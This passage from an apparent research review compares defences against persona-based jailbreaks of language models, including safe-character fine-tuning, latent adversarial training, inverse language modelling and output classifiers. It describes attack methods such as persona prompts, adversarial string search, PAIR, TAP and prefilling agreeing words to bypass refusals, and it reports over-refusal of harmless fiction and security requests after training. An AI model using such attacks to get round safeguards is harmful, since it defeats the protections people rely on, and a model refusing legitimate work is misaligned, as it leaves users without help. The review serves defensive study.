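(The paper gives 8.0% for Llama checking its own answers, but its seven individual results average 9.0%.)

The full method did best on both models, but most of the improvement came from training on safe answers. Adding the consistency loss lowered the attack success rate by a further 4.5 percentage points for Qwen and 2.0 for Llama. The benefit was also smaller for a collection of adversarial prompts used without the personas. Retraining Qwen reduced their success rate from 45.8% to 24.2%.

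The attacker adapted to the model during training, which is a strength of the design, but Li and colleagues report no test in which it searched for new personas against the finished model. The final test used personas that were new to the model, but nobody had chosen them for their ability to defeat it. The attack success rate of about 5% therefore shows that the training generalised to other personas, though an attacker who kept searching might do better.

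### Training a safer default character

Su and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can give a model a harmful character. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, used the same kind of training to give models a safe one. They had Qwen3-Max, a larger model, invent a kind, honest and capable person and answer questions as that person. They then trained smaller models on the questions and answers without including the description of the role. The objective is

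P(answer | question) ≈ P(answer | question, safe role)

so the model should behave as the safe character even when the prompt names no role.

Most of the questions came from personality tests and the World Values Survey. Pang and colleagues also turned the items into everyday situations to keep the models from just learning to fill in questionnaires. For example, "I make friends easily" became a question about attending a neighbourhood event after moving house. They added 240 harmful requests, which the character refused for reasons such as respect for other people.

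The researchers trained the comparison models on the same amount of text, consisting of general conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests. They tested both versions with harmful requests, with and without fixed jailbreak templates. In a separate test, they prefilled the start of the answer with words of agreement, which bypasses a habit of opening with a refusal.

| Model | Original | Plain refusals | Safe role | Plain refusals, prefilled | Safe role, prefilled |
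|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| LRC 4B | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

For the four base models, training on the safe role held up much better than training on plain refusals when the answer was prefilled with agreement. This suggests that the character influences more than the first few words. The safe role worked less well for the two instruct models, which had already had post-training. In the ordinary tests, attacks succeeded less often on both models after training on plain refusals than after training on the safe role. With prefilling, attacks on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct succeeded 28.6% of the time after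 training on the safe role, compared with 22.5% with no extra training. Pang and colleagues suggest that a new character is harder to learn when a model already has one. If so, the method may add little to the models people actually use.

Training LRC 4B took less than five minutes on one graphics card and worked better than describing the role in the system prompt. The description lowered the attack success rate from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training lowered it to 18.8%. None of the tests used an adaptive attack. Every template and the agreeing start were fixed in advance, so the results do not show how the safe character would respond to someone who argued with it or gradually replaced it with another.

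### Disturbing the model during training

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, also trained models on personality statements but made the exercise much harder. They used just 66 undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and trained the model to disagree with each one while a program disturbed its activations to make it agree. If h is the model's internal state and δ the disturbance, the training looks for parameters that minimise

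the largest value of loss(h + δ), over all disturbances δ up to a fixed size

where the loss is low when the model disagrees. This is called latent adversarial training. A suffix or a role can affect the answer only by changing the model's activations, so a model that resists disturbances there may resist many prompts that it never saw in training. Activation capping also acts on these activations, but it has to run every time the model answers.

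On Qwen3 8B, the training reduced success rates on HarmBench to near zero, both for plain requests and for five jailbreak methods. It took minutes on a single graphics card and did not noticeably lower scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or factual accuracy. The results for Mistral 7B, which started with much weaker safeguards, show more about the method's limits:

| Attack | Before | After |
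|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79% | 33% |
| Zou and colleagues' string search | 78% | 3% |
| AutoPrompt (older string search) | 74% | 1% |
| AutoDAN (templates) | 81% | 1% |
| PAIR (readable prompts) | 73% | 25% |
| TAP (readable prompts) | 68% | 17% |

The two string searches ran against the retrained model, so old strings alone don't explain their low success rates. Readable attacks still succeeded more often. Oddly, every attack now did worse than the plain request, perhaps because the training had made the model more likely to refuse unusual prompts or less able to answer them. An attacker can use the plain request, so the model's resistance is no better than the 33% in the first row.

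This method's success may depend less on personality than its name suggests. Merzouk and colleagues repeated the training with shuffled answers, with irrelevant traits and with the desired answers reversed. These versions could also reach low attack success rates, but they severely damaged the model's general knowledge. The disturbances therefore seem to produce much of the resistance, and suitable statements help preserve the model's abilities.

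Merzouk and colleagues call their tests only partially adaptive because they did not build an attack on the self-assessment the model had practised. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not separately measure resistance to personas.

### Inverse language modelling

Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened adversarial strings by suppressing the attention they attract. Gabrielli and colleagues tried to make the strings harder to find by changing the gradients that guide the search. Image classifiers tend to be harder to fool when their gradients point towards meaningful changes. Their method, inverse language modelling, applies this idea to text.

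During training, the model predicts the continuation of a text as usual. The program then calculates the gradients at the input tokens and uses them to predict what those tokens were:

loss = error in predicting the continuation + 2 × error in recovering the input

If the gradients point back towards the real words, they should be less useful for finding nonsense that has the same effect.

The experiment used a tiny three-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An attack succeeded if the search found a nonsense opening that made a given continuation more likely than the original opening did. Attacks succeeded 95.9% of the time against the ordinary model and 82.8% of the time against the version that was best at recovering missing text. That version predicted normal stories almost as well as the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 5.08 compared with 4.83.

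Another version, which had to recover hidden tokens, reduced the success rate to 0.8%. The researchers trained it again and got the same result, but said the result needed deeper investigation. The training may have made the gradients useless to this search without removing the strings it was looking for. A search that did not rely on gradients could test this. The model had no safety training and nothing to refuse, so the experiment cannot show whether the method would prevent jailbreaks.

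### Checking the answer

A harmful answer is usually readable even if the prompt that produced it was not. A separate model, called an output classifier, can therefore evaluate the answer the user would receive without considering the role or string.

Li and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, in which the model checks its own answer. This check stopped more persona attacks than SmoothLLM did on both models, but fewer than retraining did. The researchers did not report how often it blocked harmless answers, and the personas were not designed to produce answers that would pass it.

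A separate classifier can be stronger than the model it protects, but its operator must choose how readily it blocks answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million answers, it will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 5,000 harmless ones, so around 98% of the blocked answers will be harmless. If the operator lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, the classifier will block only about 500 harmless answers, but it will probably miss more harmful ones.

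A classifier is most useful when it fails on different attacks than the model does. If an attack gets a harmful answer from the model 5% of the time and the classifier misses 5% of those answers, 0.25% of attempts succeed. But a role that gets the model to hide harmful instructions in a story may also make them harder for the classifier to recognise. If the classifier misses 40% of these answers, the success rate is 2%, eight times as high.

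Trajectory Labs tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity. This is some evidence about how safeguards of this kind hold up under pressure, because testers who can change their approach are a harder test than a fixed set of templates. However, they tested the model and its safeguards together, so the result doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed.

### The cost to fiction, teaching and simulation

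The training methods all made models less willing to answer at least some harmless requests. Models that refuse harmful role-play more often may also refuse a novelist who wants a convincing threat from a kidnapper, or a bank that wants a realistic scam call for training its staff.

The increase was smallest for persona-invariant alignment. On five sets of harmless requests, the average refusal rate rose from 5.4% to 9.1% for Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% for Llama. The consistency loss helped here as well for Qwen, whose rate was 11.4% without it. Scores on CharacterEval, a Chinese test of role-playing, fell only slightly. But the study did not test whether the retrained models could still write a convincing criminal, which is different from playing an ordinary character well. It also did not test whether a persona still changed their answers to political or moral questions, which researchers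 need when they simulate surveys.

Merzouk and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, including requests for fiction and for explanations of computer security. The model refused 53% of them before training on personality statements and 66% afterwards. Latent adversarial training on explicit harmful requests instead raised the refusal rate to 99%. In Pang and colleagues' tests, models with the safe role fully answered only 35.6% to 66.4% of a set of harmless requests, depending on the model, though this was usually better than after training on plain refusals.

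A model can sometimes stay in a role while refusing a harmful request. A kidnapper in a novel has to sound threatening but rarely needs a workable kidnapping method. In an example published by Li and colleagues, the retrained model declines to give dangerous instructions while keeping some of its assigned character's voice. The scam call is a harder case, because a script that makes a good training exercise might also work on a real customer.

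None of these studies measured how well a model distinguishes harmful from legitimate requests within the same role. That would require pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, with the same persona and scenario, like the pairs Chowdhury and colleagues used to study refusal.
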